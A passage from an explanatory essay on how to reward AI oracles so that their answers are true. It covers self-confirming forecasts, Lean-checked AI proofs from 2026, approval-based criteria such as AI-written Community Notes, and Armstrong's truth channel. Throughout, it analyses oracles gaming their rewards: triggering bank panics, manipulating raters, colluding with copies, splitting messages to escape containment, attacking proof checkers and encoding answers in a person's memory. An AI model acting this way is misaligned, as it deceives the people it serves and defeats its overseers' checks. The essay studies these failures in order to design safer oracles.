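By the same rule, the profit always ends up 30% above a perfect counterfactual forecast. If each company comes up equally often, the average squared error is about 19, so the typical error is more than 4 on forecasts that run from 0 to 25. Someone who checked only the published record would conclude that the oracle was mediocre.

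For its forecast to come true, the oracle must publish a number $o$ that satisfies $o = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.6\,o$, which gives $o = 10.5$. The company then makes $4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5$, and the record shows a perfect prediction. This is a self-confirming prediction, since the company would have made only 6 if the oracle had published nothing. An oracle could also approach this number by accident. If each new forecast simply repeats the last published result, the forecasts go 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and on towards 10.5.

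Whether 6 or 10.5 is the better answer depends on how the asker will use it. The counterfactual number seems right for warnings. A forecast that an outbreak will kill 10,000 people if nobody acts is useful, even if the warning then saves most of them and the forecast looks wrong afterwards. But a company budgeting for its tax bill needs to know what it will actually earn.

Self-confirming predictions are more dangerous when more than one forecast would confirm itself. Suppose an oracle publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 95%, depositors panic and the chance really is 95%. If it publishes 20%, most depositors stay calm and the chance really is 20%. Both forecasts are honest and calibrated, but the expected squared error is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$ for the forecast of 95% and $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ for the forecast of 20%. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its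 published forecasts therefore scores better by causing the panic, because the outcome is then more certain.

A proper scoring rule can even reward an oracle for publishing a probability that differs from its own estimate. Suppose the bank's chance of failing is 10% plus 0.6 times whatever probability the oracle publishes. If the oracle publishes 25%, the real chance is also 25% (10% plus 15%), and the expected squared error is 0.1875. If it publishes 0%, the real chance is 10%, but the expected squared error falls to 0.1. The earlier proof doesn't apply because $m$ now changes with $o$.

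To reduce the problem, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer doesn't change when the answer is published. This advice is for oracles whose answers people always read, including their own "low-bandwidth" design, which picks from a short list of allowed answers. "Which company will make the most profit?" could fail this test in their fictional economy, where a company that would otherwise make 2 makes 25.4 if the oracle forecasts 40 for it, enough to overtake the leader's 25. But applying the test requires some idea of what would happen without the answer, which may be just what the asker doesn't know.

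The more recent work on Scientist AI puts the requirement on the predictor, which should not let any preference about the consequences influence its probabilities. That would rule out bringing down a bank to get a better score. It doesn't by itself seem to settle whether the predictor should publish 95% or 20%, since either would be accurate. The counterfactual oracle avoids the choice by answering a slightly different question, which makes little difference when publication hardly affects the outcome, as with the date of an eclipse.

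### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics is currently the strongest case for machine marking. Whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on who reads about it, so publishing an answer can't make it true. A machine can also mark a proof without waiting for an outcome.

The machine is a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Most proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. A human referee can accept a wrong step that looks familiar, but a sound kernel will reject it.

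On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. For the rest, mathematicians have only the written argument to check.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair the proof. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the share with problems is probably higher, since nobody could have read most of the collection in a day.

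Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help readers judge the model as an oracle, because a list of selected successes doesn't show how often it is right.

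Human readers have found the manuscripts hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that if a stranger had emailed him some of them, he would probably have deleted them. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and ChatGPT called it "a serious hallucination". This is one AI's opinion of another AI's work, and without a formal proof or a patient expert there is no way to tell whether it is right.

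Patient experts have made progress on at least one result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann Hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's manuscripts make the weaker claim that none has a real part above 7/8 or, in a separate manuscript, above 11/12. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent ones by AI. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (2026), Alexander Dunn, one of the mathematicians whose earlier techniques the proof uses, said on 22 October that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct. He and others were still reviewing it. A person had edited that manuscript for readability, which presumably helped.

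OpenAI also announced on 26 October that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so for now everyone else has to rely on the committee's judgment.

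### Does the formal statement match the question?

When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms that the proof establishes a particular formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches what the asker meant. Suppose someone wants to know whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets "greater than 2" when writing the question in Lean. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which is even and isn't the sum of two primes. The oracle could return a short, valid disproof, and Lean would accept it, but the asker would learn nothing about the original question.

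Mathematicians had to check for this kind of mismatch in November, in the most prominent case so far. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI, Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of code, far too many for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities nevertheless declared full confidence in it a day later. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

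- The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles, and dozens of people have reproduced this.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, some of which outsiders had written in different programming languages.

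Software can do everything on this list except decide whether the statement is the right one. For example, Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an author could "prove" anything by adding a false axiom.

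The communities also guarded against malicious code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, which kept them away from anything harmful in the original files. This was sensible even without suspecting Alpöge or Claude, because an oracle that earns reward whenever a program accepts its proof has an incentive to attack the program. The marking is trustworthy only if such attacks fail.

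Confirming the statement was comparatively easy here because the hypothesis is famous and short, and specialists had agreed on its formal version before the proof existed. Confirming the statement of a new question with unfamiliar definitions would take them much more work, particularly if the oracle had written the formal version itself.

A formal proof can also fail to match the written one. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said they don't, and released a paper and a proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they differ. For example, one estimate in OpenAI's paper uses four extra derivatives where the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, which makes the Lean version weaker.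 Elsewhere, both the bound and the method for reaching it differ.

They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't say that the paper is wrong. But they argue that Lean checked a different argument from the one in the paper, so the paper still needs ordinary peer review. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

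An AI that translates a proof into Lean keeps revising its version until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process checks whether the translation still follows the original reasoning. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the true claim that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They gave a chatbot a bad proof that factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because it gives $-1$ at $x=0$, where the expression equals 1. The chatbot was supposed to translate this proof, but it worked out the correct factors and returned a valid Lean proof. A student who used Lean to check their homework this way would wrongly conclude that their own proof was correct.

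Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version. The researchers did this themselves and found the work delicate and very slow.

None of this matters much to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to understand the proof or reuse one of its steps. Alpöge didn't publish a written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* he admits that his Lean code is "full of garbage" but compiles. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. As of 26 November,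 mathematicians had no readable account of the argument to scrutinise.

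## Indirect criteria that stand in for truth

The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its prize on the basis of publication, scrutiny and acceptance, because these usually separate correct proofs from wrong ones. Its conditions don't mention truth. They use an indirect criterion, a measurable result that stands in for truth because true answers tend to produce it.

An oracle's developer can reward such a result without defining "true", even for questions that nobody could write in Lean. But a false answer might produce the same result, and an AI that trains on the result has an incentive to find such answers. How much this matters depends on what the criterion measures and whether anyone would notice when a false answer meets it.

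### Later outcomes

An oracle can be rewarded for how things turn out after people read its answer, as in Armstrong's Confirmed Selective Oracle. In his example, someone wants to know which of 1,000 stocks will rise the most over the coming year. The oracle is "selective" because it can only output the name of one of those stocks. It is "confirmed" because a year later people type in the stock's rank among the 1,000. The oracle's only goal is to make that number as small as possible.

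An oracle with this goal should name a stock that it expects to do well, which isn't quite what the person asked. Suppose stock A has a 30% chance of finishing 1st and a 70% chance of finishing 900th, stock B is certain to finish 100th, and no other stock is as likely as A to finish 1st. A is the best answer to "Which stock will rise the most?" But its average rank is about 630, so the oracle names B. An investor might be happy with B, as long as they don't take the answer to mean that B will come first.

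The low-bandwidth oracle, the second design in Armstrong and O'Rourke, uses the same idea over a week and turns the rank into a reward:

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

Here $L$ is the list of allowed answers, $|L|$ is its length and $r(o)$ is the rank of the chosen answer $o$. With 1,000 stocks, rank 1 earns $999/999 = 1$, rank 100 earns $900/999$, or about 0.90, and rank 1,000 earns 0. Even a random pick would score 0.90 or higher one time in ten, so users need many rounds to tell skill from luck.

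The developers keep the list short for safety. A name from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, which leaves little room for persuasion, and the developers leave out any answer that might get the oracle released. Splitting a bigger question between oracles can remove this protection. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a question with 1,024 possible answers and two oracles, each of which may safely send 5 bits. Unless the developers can check and reward the first half of the answer before they ask for the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could do the same over several questions if it maximized its total reward, so it must maximize only the reward for its current answer.

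Armstrong himself calls the confirmed oracle's goal very unsafe. An AI that minimises a number people type in has reason to influence those people, since they can type "1" however badly the stock has done. He therefore wants the oracle sealed off, with no clarifying questions and very little observation. He also wants it completely reset between questions so that it doesn't cooperate with its own copies. A false entry about a stock would be easy to catch, because anyone can compare the typed rank with the exchange's records.

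A harder problem to catch is that people can read the answer before the outcome is known and change the outcome by acting on it. If they buy the stock that the oracle named, its price may rise, making the prediction self-confirming. An answer can also make itself wrong. Suppose beaches A, B and C would get 100, 150 and 400 visitors on Sunday, and an oracle has to name the quietest. Its answer sends 200 more people to the beach it names. If it names A, A gets 300 visitors and B is the quietest. If it names B or C, A is the quietest, so no answer it can give will be right.

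Armstrong and O'Rourke's advice to ask questions whose best answer survives publication has an exact form. They call a question "top answer preserving" if

$$\arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}(R(o') \mid o = \varnothing) = \arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}(R(o'))$$

where $o=\varnothing$ means that the oracle gives a blank answer. The beach question fails, because A is the uniquely best answer only while nobody hears it. Armstrong is relaxed about mild failures. If users' reactions mean that the oracle can only get them into the top ten stocks, they have still done very well. Developers could measure the effect by withholding a random sample of answers, as the counterfactual oracle does, and comparing how the named options fare when people know about them and when they don't.

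Some outcomes are not recorded on any exchange. If an oracle picks the most promising research project from a list and someone funds it, there is nothing to compare the project with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. They allow the assessment to be entirely subjective. An oracle with no insight would win about half of these comparisons, and would win 15 or more out of 20 only about 2% of the time. A long winning record is therefore good evidence that the oracle can predict the assessor's opinion.

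The assessor's opinion may not track scientific value. An assessor who likes striking early results will reward projects that produce them, even if the results later turn out to be wrong. The oracle could therefore build the same winning record by choosing valuable projects or merely striking ones. Hiding the oracle's choice from the assessor would remove some bias, and a second assessment five years later would catch some of the early results that didn't last. But the oracle can still exploit the assessor's taste through which projects it chooses from the list, without sending a persuasive message.

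### More accurate beliefs, unchanged values

Armstrong's proposal on LessWrong would reward an oracle for making human beliefs about a question more accurate while leaving human values unchanged, or nearly so. Beliefs here are about how the world is, and values are about how someone wants it to be. The list of atoms would earn no reward, because no reader would learn anything useful from it. The limit on changing values is meant to prevent social engineering, such as an answer that informs readers well but also makes them want to set the oracle free.

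For forecasts, the change in belief is easy to score. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 70% chance that her cellar will flood this winter. She reads the oracle's answer and lowers this to 20%, and the cellar stays dry. Her squared error has fallen from 0.49 to 0.04, so the oracle scores 0.45. Without a later outcome, someone has to judge which beliefs are accurate, which is the problem the developer started with.

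It is harder to check that her values stayed the same. Suppose she would have paid up to £700 for a pump before she read the answer, but only £200 afterwards. If a flood would be as bad for her as losing £1,000, the fall in her estimate of its chance from 70% to 20% explains the whole change, since 70% of £1,000 is £700 and 20% is £200. But she would also offer £200 if she still put the chance at 70% and cared much less about the cellar, so that a flood seemed only as bad as losing £286. Her choice about the pump would be the same whether her belief or her values had changed.

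The developer can ask her for the probability directly, which helps here. It helps less with opinions that mix factual claims and values, such as "this neighbourhood is dangerous", which is partly a claim about crime and partly a view about how much crime is too much. Forbidding any change in what people want would also be too strict, because someone who learns that a charity wastes its money ought to want to give it less.

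Armstrong expected this difficulty. He pointed out that a clear line between beliefs and values would make a safe oracle much easier to build, and he took this as a reason to suspect that the line is hard to draw. Commenters also asked whether human values are stable, or whether the brain contains anything that could be called values. One reply was that many of people's preferences stay much the same from day to day, which is enough to talk about values approximately. Another was that human values have only ever covered a tiny part of the range of possible values, so they are almost fixed compared with what an AI might have, although small moral changes can still have huge consequences. That last point seems more important for an oracle, because a slight increase in its readers' trust in machines might be enough.

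A developer could look for such changes by giving a second group of readers the same facts from a dull source, such as a table. If the oracle's readers end up wanting different things than the table's readers do, the oracle has probably changed more than their beliefs. This test only works when someone other than the oracle already has the facts.

### Approval after reflection

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that an AI estimate how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and take the action with the highest expected rating. For an AI that only answers questions, the actions are answers. The criterion refers to a rating the overseer may never give, unlike training on ordinary ratings, which rewards whatever a judge says at the time.

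The AI is supposed to predict the verdict without trying to influence it, so it should have less reason to manipulate the overseer than the Confirmed Selective Oracle has. Christiano also expects mistakes to be mild. If the overseer rates carelessly, the AI becomes half-hearted, whereas an AI with a wrong goal would pursue it aggressively and hide the problem. This is less reassuring for an oracle than for a robot, because an oracle's careless answers can look just like its careful ones, while a robot's half-hearted work is usually easy to see.

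The overseer also has to choose the ratings carefully. Suppose the oracle assigns a 99% chance to a mushroom being edible and a 1% chance to it being deadly, and predicts that the overseer will know which it is. If the overseer always gives 1 to the better answer and 0 to the other, "eat it" has an expected rating of 0.99 and "leave it" has 0.01, so the oracle recommends eating the mushroom. Because missing lunch does very little harm, the overseer might instead rate "leave it" at 0.995 when the mushroom is edible and at 1 when it is deadly. "Leave it" then has an expected rating of about 0.995, higher than the 0.99 for "eat it", so the oracle recommends leaving the mushroom.

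The main objection is that the AI inherits the overseer's blind spots. Christiano accepts that the result is limited by whichever of the two is less able. In the village bridge example, a judge with a free afternoon might distrust the half-remembered guidebook, visit the bridge, find the plaque and change their answer from 1884 to 1878. But no amount of thought would recover the lost record of the true date, 1874. Even an oracle that had worked out the true date would score higher by saying 1878, unless it could explain its evidence to the judge.

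An overseer may also approve of an answer because they misunderstood it, and an AI that searches hard for approval will tend to find such answers. Christiano suggests applying the same test of approval to the AI's internal decisions, so that it wouldn't look for the overseer's errors unless the overseer approved of the search. He also wants to strengthen the overseer as the AI improves. He doesn't think longer reflection is always better, because years of thought might change the overseer's priorities as well as correct their errors. He prefers something like a few hours of thought at a desk under normal conditions.

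Using this approach to build an oracle is circular in the easiest version that Christiano describes, because the developer must already have an oracle, a system that can put a probability on any sentence. The developer asks that system how the overseer would rate each action. Without it, the AI has to learn from examples of considered verdicts, which take time to collect.

Developers can at least test whether more time would change judges' verdicts. They could give some judges five minutes to assess a set of answers and give others a day. If the two groups' verdicts differ, the quick ones are a poor guide to considered opinion. If they agree, the judges may be right, or they may share a mistake that a day's thought doesn't correct.

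### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, uses disagreement among judges to guard against some shared mistakes. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who have usually disagreed in the past support it.

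An explainer, *Community Notes by X*, sets out the core of the algorithm. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as a sum of four terms:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

$\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, $i_u$ reflects how generous the user is, and $i_n$ reflects how well people rate the note after accounting for the other terms. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale that the algorithm finds in the data. In practice, negative numbers roughly correspond to the political left and positive numbers to the right, so the product $f_u f_n$ is positive when the user and the note are on the same side.

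The algorithm picks the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on $\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$ than on the two $f$ terms. Politics therefore explains as much of the ratings as it can, and $i_n$ gets what is left. The note counts as helpful if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so that strongly partisan notes fail. (There are further rules, and the exact numbers may have changed.)

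Suppose two notes have ten ratings each, eight of them "helpful". Put left-leaning raters at −0.8 and right-leaning raters at 0.8, set $\mu=0.3$ and $i_u=0$, and ignore the penalty. All eight people who like the first note are on the left, and both critics are on the right. The best fit is $f_n=-0.625$ and $i_n=0.2$:

$$0.3 + 0.2 + (-0.8)(-0.625) = 1 \qquad\qquad 0.3 + 0.2 + (0.8)(-0.625) = 0$$

The second note has five raters on each side, and four of the five on each side like it. The best fit is now $f_n=0$ and $i_n=0.5$, which predicts 0.8 for everyone. Both notes have 80% support, but only the second reaches the threshold.

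This measures approval across a political divide. It will miss any falsehood that both sides find plausible, because the model has only one scale and people who disagree about medicine or finance may be close together on it. It will also hold back a true note that one side dislikes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street, describes a filter that blocks a note with one-sided early support even if most of its ratings are positive.

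Organised voting is another weakness. The Columbia Journalism Review followed a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note was rated helpful in about three hours. The account that made the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and the note lost its helpful status after about a day. X publishes its ratings, so researchers can look for sudden shifts like this one.

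### Notes written by AI

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. R Street counted 93 AI notes that month and 8,109 in February 2026. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May, according to the news outlet Indicator. People still rate the notes. Since February, volunteers have also been able to work on drafts by X's AI model, Grok. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Grok as revising its text in response to their ratings and suggestions.

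R Street reports that raters judged 88.8% of the AI notes that reached a verdict between September and March to be helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. But only about a fifth of the AI notes reached a verdict. R Street treats the verdicts as a measure of quality and doesn't check the notes' accuracy separately.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) more carefully compared 1,614 notes that their own AI writer published between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13% against 18%), but the AI notes usually came later and so collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. Among raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had the higher average score (0.21 against 0.18). Centrist raters favoured them by about 10 percentage points, and the lead shrank towards both political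 extremes, especially the right.

Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings, which are better evidence about accuracy. Among ratings that found some fault, raters marked AI notes as "incorrect" about as often as human notes (24.0% vs. 22.6%). AI notes also drew fewer bad ratings, so raters may have called them incorrect less often overall. The AI notes did better on sources and neutral language. Much of their advantage seems to have come from qualities other than accuracy, at least as far as raters could tell.

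Raters complained more often that AI notes weren't needed, in 36.6% of cases against 25.7%. One of R Street's examples is a note that correctly gave the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. Raters rejected the note even though it would pass a pure accuracy test, so on this point the indirect criterion comes closer to informative accuracy than a truth check would.

The largest AI writer of Community Notes now trains on raters' approval. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, the Community Writer, which the paper's own team built at SpaceXAI, X's parent company. It produced 52% of all helpful notes in June 2026. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok trained on notes people had found helpful. Another customised model predicts whether raters will approve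 of a draft, and a filter compares drafts with the writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures. After publication, a further model tracks each note's ratings and, after as few as three, can delete a note that looks likely to fail.

The deletions make some statistics hard to interpret. A note deleted before raters can reject it doesn't count as a rejection, so a measure like R Street's would make any writer that deletes its weak notes early look better than it is.

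X's rules also push other AI writers to please raters. To start publishing, a writer must show that at least 95% of its recent notes have links that load and at least 98% aren't abusive, and a model must predict that enough of them will please raters. A link to a real page that doesn't address the claim would pass the first check. After that, a writer may publish 50 notes a day if its helpful notes exceed its rejected ones by 10% of its output, and 500 a day if they exceed them by 20%. The Community Writer goes beyond these rules by searching the web and using a filter that compares images in the post with screenshots of the sources. But its designers tuned the whole system to maximise helpful notes, and that target doesn't discourage it from writing false notes that raters would accept.

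Little of the evidence on whether raters accept false notes concerns AI writers. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study, from before X admitted AI writers, in which 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) is less encouraging, because its automated checker disagreed with the raters about the correctness of 14.0% of the health notes they had voted helpful. Two human experts then reviewed 89 notes that the checker had called relevant but incorrect, and the paper concludes that voters "often reward stylistic fluency over factual rigor". The checker can also be wrong, so the 14.0% isn't an error rate, but the result is a warning for a system that learns fluency from votes.

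*Fact-check?* (2026) reports the newest figures, which cover posts that received notes. X displayed a note flagging the post on 7.0% of posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. The system therefore favours correcting false posts, but individual ratings separated the two groups only weakly. Raters marked notes "helpful" 54.7% of the time when the post was false by Grok's verdict and 47.8% of the time when it was true. Some notes on true posts were probably fair, since 37.4% of the displayed notes on those posts added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. Grok is also an awkward reference because versions of it write the Community Writer's notes. If Grok misjudges a true post as false, it may both write the mistaken note and confirm it.

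Raters have stopped some AI errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found a note apparently written without information about Donald Trump's second term, and raters kept it off the site. Another AI writer claimed that MSNBC's video of a large protest in Boston in October 2025 was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but people shared screenshots of the draft, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

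Nobody seems to have published an expert audit of the AI notes that raters approved. Specialists would need to check a random sample of these notes against primary sources, without seeing the ratings. Until someone does this, the high approval of AI notes is good evidence that people across the political divide like them, but much weaker evidence that they are true.

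## Passing the answer through a person

A "helpful" rating on a Community Note shows that someone liked the note, but not that they learned anything from it. Stuart Armstrong's truth channel tests whether a person has learned from an AI's explanation. The person answers a question about the subject after the AI explains it, and the AI is rewarded only if the answer is right.

Armstrong proposed the design on 1 February 2017 in *Humans as a truth channel*. His earlier oracle designs relied on a formal question or an indirect criterion, and he wanted a more direct way to get an AI to tell people the truth so that they understand it. He explained the reasoning five days later in *True understanding comes from passing exams*. He thinks getting the truth out of an oracle is conceptually fairly easy, because developers can have it report some formal property of its world model. But that truth can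 mislead, as when an oracle reports that a plan will reduce cancer and omits that everyone will be dead. It can also be incomprehensible, as in Armstrong's example of a claim that certain protein ratios will rise with the average electronegativity in the Earth's orbit, which would mean little even to an expert.

### One question, one reply

Suppose a councillor wants to know what her town will be like if the council builds a flood wall. The developers first describe the town with a large set of exactly defined variables, such as water levels, insurance premiums and traffic counts. Two AIs start with the same probability distribution over these variables, $P$, which assumes that the wall goes up. The test then runs as follows:

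1. The first AI studies new evidence, such as a survey of the riverbed, and updates $P$ to $P'$.
2. It talks to the councillor in ordinary language and tries to get her to understand $P'$.
3. A program draws one yes/no question at random from a very large set. It might be "Is variable 4,117 above 0.62 at step 300?"
4. The second AI, which knows only $P$, puts the question into plain words: "Two years after the wall goes up, will heavy rain leave more than a foot of water in the lower meadow?"
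5. The councillor answers yes or no by herself.
6. Both AIs earn a reward if her answer is right.

The first AI doesn't know which question is coming. If there are $N$ questions, its expected reward is the councillor's average chance of success over all of them:

$$\mathbb{E}(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Pr(\text{she answers question } i \text{ correctly})$$

When $N$ is in the billions, the first AI should do best by giving her a good general picture of the town with the wall.

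### The faults that the details repair

Armstrong builds this up from a much simpler idea, in which the first AI tells a person some facts and the person passes them on to the second AI. But the first AI could give her a string of code to memorise, and the second could decode it without her understanding any of it. So Armstrong requires her to answer a question about the facts herself.

Nobody can answer ten million questions, but one question drawn at random can work as an exam on all of them. A school exam that covers one topic from a long syllabus works the same way. The pupils have to study the whole syllabus because they don't know which topic will come up.

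The second AI also has an incentive to extract the answer from the councillor. If it could talk to her at length, it could work out what the first AI had told her and then tell her what to reply. Armstrong therefore allows it no contact with her. It writes its version of the question without seeing or hearing her, and her own yes or no counts as the answer.

If the first AI knew that the exam came from a short list, it could have her memorise the answers. With a billion questions this is nearly useless, since memorising 1,000 answers would raise her expected score from 50% to 50.00005%. But a person is unlikely to be able to read the questions in a set that large, so Armstrong needs the second AI. If people could understand the questions as written, the first AI could answer them directly.

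The balance of the questions matters too. If the right answer were "no" 99% of the time, the first AI could tell the councillor to say "no" to everything, and she would score 99%. Armstrong includes the negation of every question in the set, so this trick scores exactly 50%. He also picks questions whose answers are close to 50-50 under $P$, so a little new evidence can tip them either way.

Running the exam after every conversation would be slow and expensive, so Armstrong makes it a surprise test, which might follow one conversation in a thousand. The first AI can't predict which conversations will be tested, so it has a reason to explain things properly every time. The surprise test works much like the erasure event in the counterfactual oracle. However, nobody reads the oracle's answer when it counts for reward, while the councillor has always heard the explanation before her exam, a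 difference Armstrong doesn't discuss. If the developers wait for real events before marking her reply, she may act on what she learned and change those events.

### Marking the reply

The truth channel is meant to be more direct than a formal question or an indirect criterion, but Armstrong says that the distribution still has to be formally defined. In the flood wall example, someone has to define variable 4,117 and thousands of others. This is easier than defining "a true and informative answer", because the formal definition is needed only for the exam, and the conversation with the councillor can be as informal as the first AI makes it.

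Someone also has to decide which reply is right. Armstrong told a commenter that the councillor's reply should be accurate, or at least accurate by the first AI's estimate. He doesn't explore the large difference between these two standards.

Comparing her reply with what really happens would test whether it is true, but often the outcome she was asked about never occurs. If the council votes against the wall, nobody will ever observe the meadow two years after the wall goes up. Developers could use only the towns that do build walls, but these probably differ from the towns that don't, as in the bus route example.

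Marking her reply against the first AI's estimate works whether or not anyone builds the wall, but it lets her pass by learning the AI's mistakes. In the village bridge example, the AI believes the bridge opened in 1871, when it actually opened in 1874. A person who learned "1871" from the AI would get full marks. The channel would be testing how well the AI conveys its beliefs, which is still very useful if the main worry about capable oracles is that they know things their judges don't.

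This version also requires the developers to read the estimate out of the AI, which they can't reliably do with a language model. And the estimate has to stay fixed while the AI learns to explain it. Otherwise the AI could score higher by changing what it believes, a variant of the strategic delusion that worried Evans and colleagues. For example, an AI that came to believe "the wall will change nothing" could get almost every councillor through the exam, because that claim is very easy to teach. The developers could guard against this by training the forecasting part first, on questions with known outcomes, and then freezing it while they train the part that talks to people.

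### Passing without understanding

Even with a perfect answer key, the councillor might pass without understanding much. One commenter asked why a form that is easy to memorise should involve understanding, since the first AI might just compress the answers into something a person can store. The reply was that a person still has to work through the compressed version in their head, and that understanding helps people do this.

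Another commenter described a more specific attack. The first AI has the person imagine a row of coloured objects in a "memory palace", an old technique for remembering lists. The second AI then rewords a technical question as "Is the third object in the palace a warm colour?" To do this, it needs only the location where the first AI stored the answer. Armstrong accepted that this could work if memorising beats understanding, but he thought it would be brittle because both AIs would need the exact arrangement. Developers could make the attack harder by pairing the first AI with a second AI that it has never trained with. They could also have someone screen the reworded questions and reject any that mention objects in a palace.

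A subtler failure is that the second AI may substitute an easier question. It is rewarded when the councillor's reply is right, not when its wording is faithful. If "Is variable 4,117 above 0.62 at step 300?" nearly always has the same answer as "Do walls keep rivers out of fields?", the AI is more likely to be rewarded for asking her about walls. She would get it right, and the developers would believe that she had understood something about the lower meadow. It is also unclear how many technical questions have a faithful plain version. One commenter could only think of examples like asking whether a system's 2,356th parameter will be larger than 21.783 after a certain time.

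The second AI must also be ignorant of the answer, or it could give it away. For example, the councillor could infer from the question "Will the meadow *really* still flood, even with a wall?" that they should say no. In Armstrong's version, the second AI knows only $P$, so it has nothing to give away. This is hard to arrange with today's language models, which have mostly read the same things, so the second AI may already know the evidence unless it is truly new. A commenter suggested making the second AI by rolling the first one back to before it saw the evidence, but noted that this gets difficult if the first AI later learned other things that both copies should share. Armstrong considered this problem less serious than the choice of questions, since the design at least specifies what to aim for.

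The channel also works only if the person still thinks for herself. In *Hacking humans* (2017), posted the same day, Armstrong says that the channel is vulnerable to an AI that completely overwhelms a person's independence. He also put off the question of how to deal with "siren worlds", futures that an AI has optimised to look good to people. Both problems concern what happens to the councillor in step 2, and the later steps would not reveal them if she passed the exam.

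### Questions that nobody cares about

Most facts about a town are boring, so a random question will usually be about a boring one. Suppose the wall would flood the hospital, and this affects 10 questions out of 10,000. Telling the councillor about it raises her chance of getting each of those right from 50% to 100%, which adds 0.05 percentage points to her expected score. If a lecture on traffic counts adds a full percentage point, the first AI has a much stronger incentive to talk about traffic. She could pass comfortably and still vote for a wall she would have hated had she known about the flooding.

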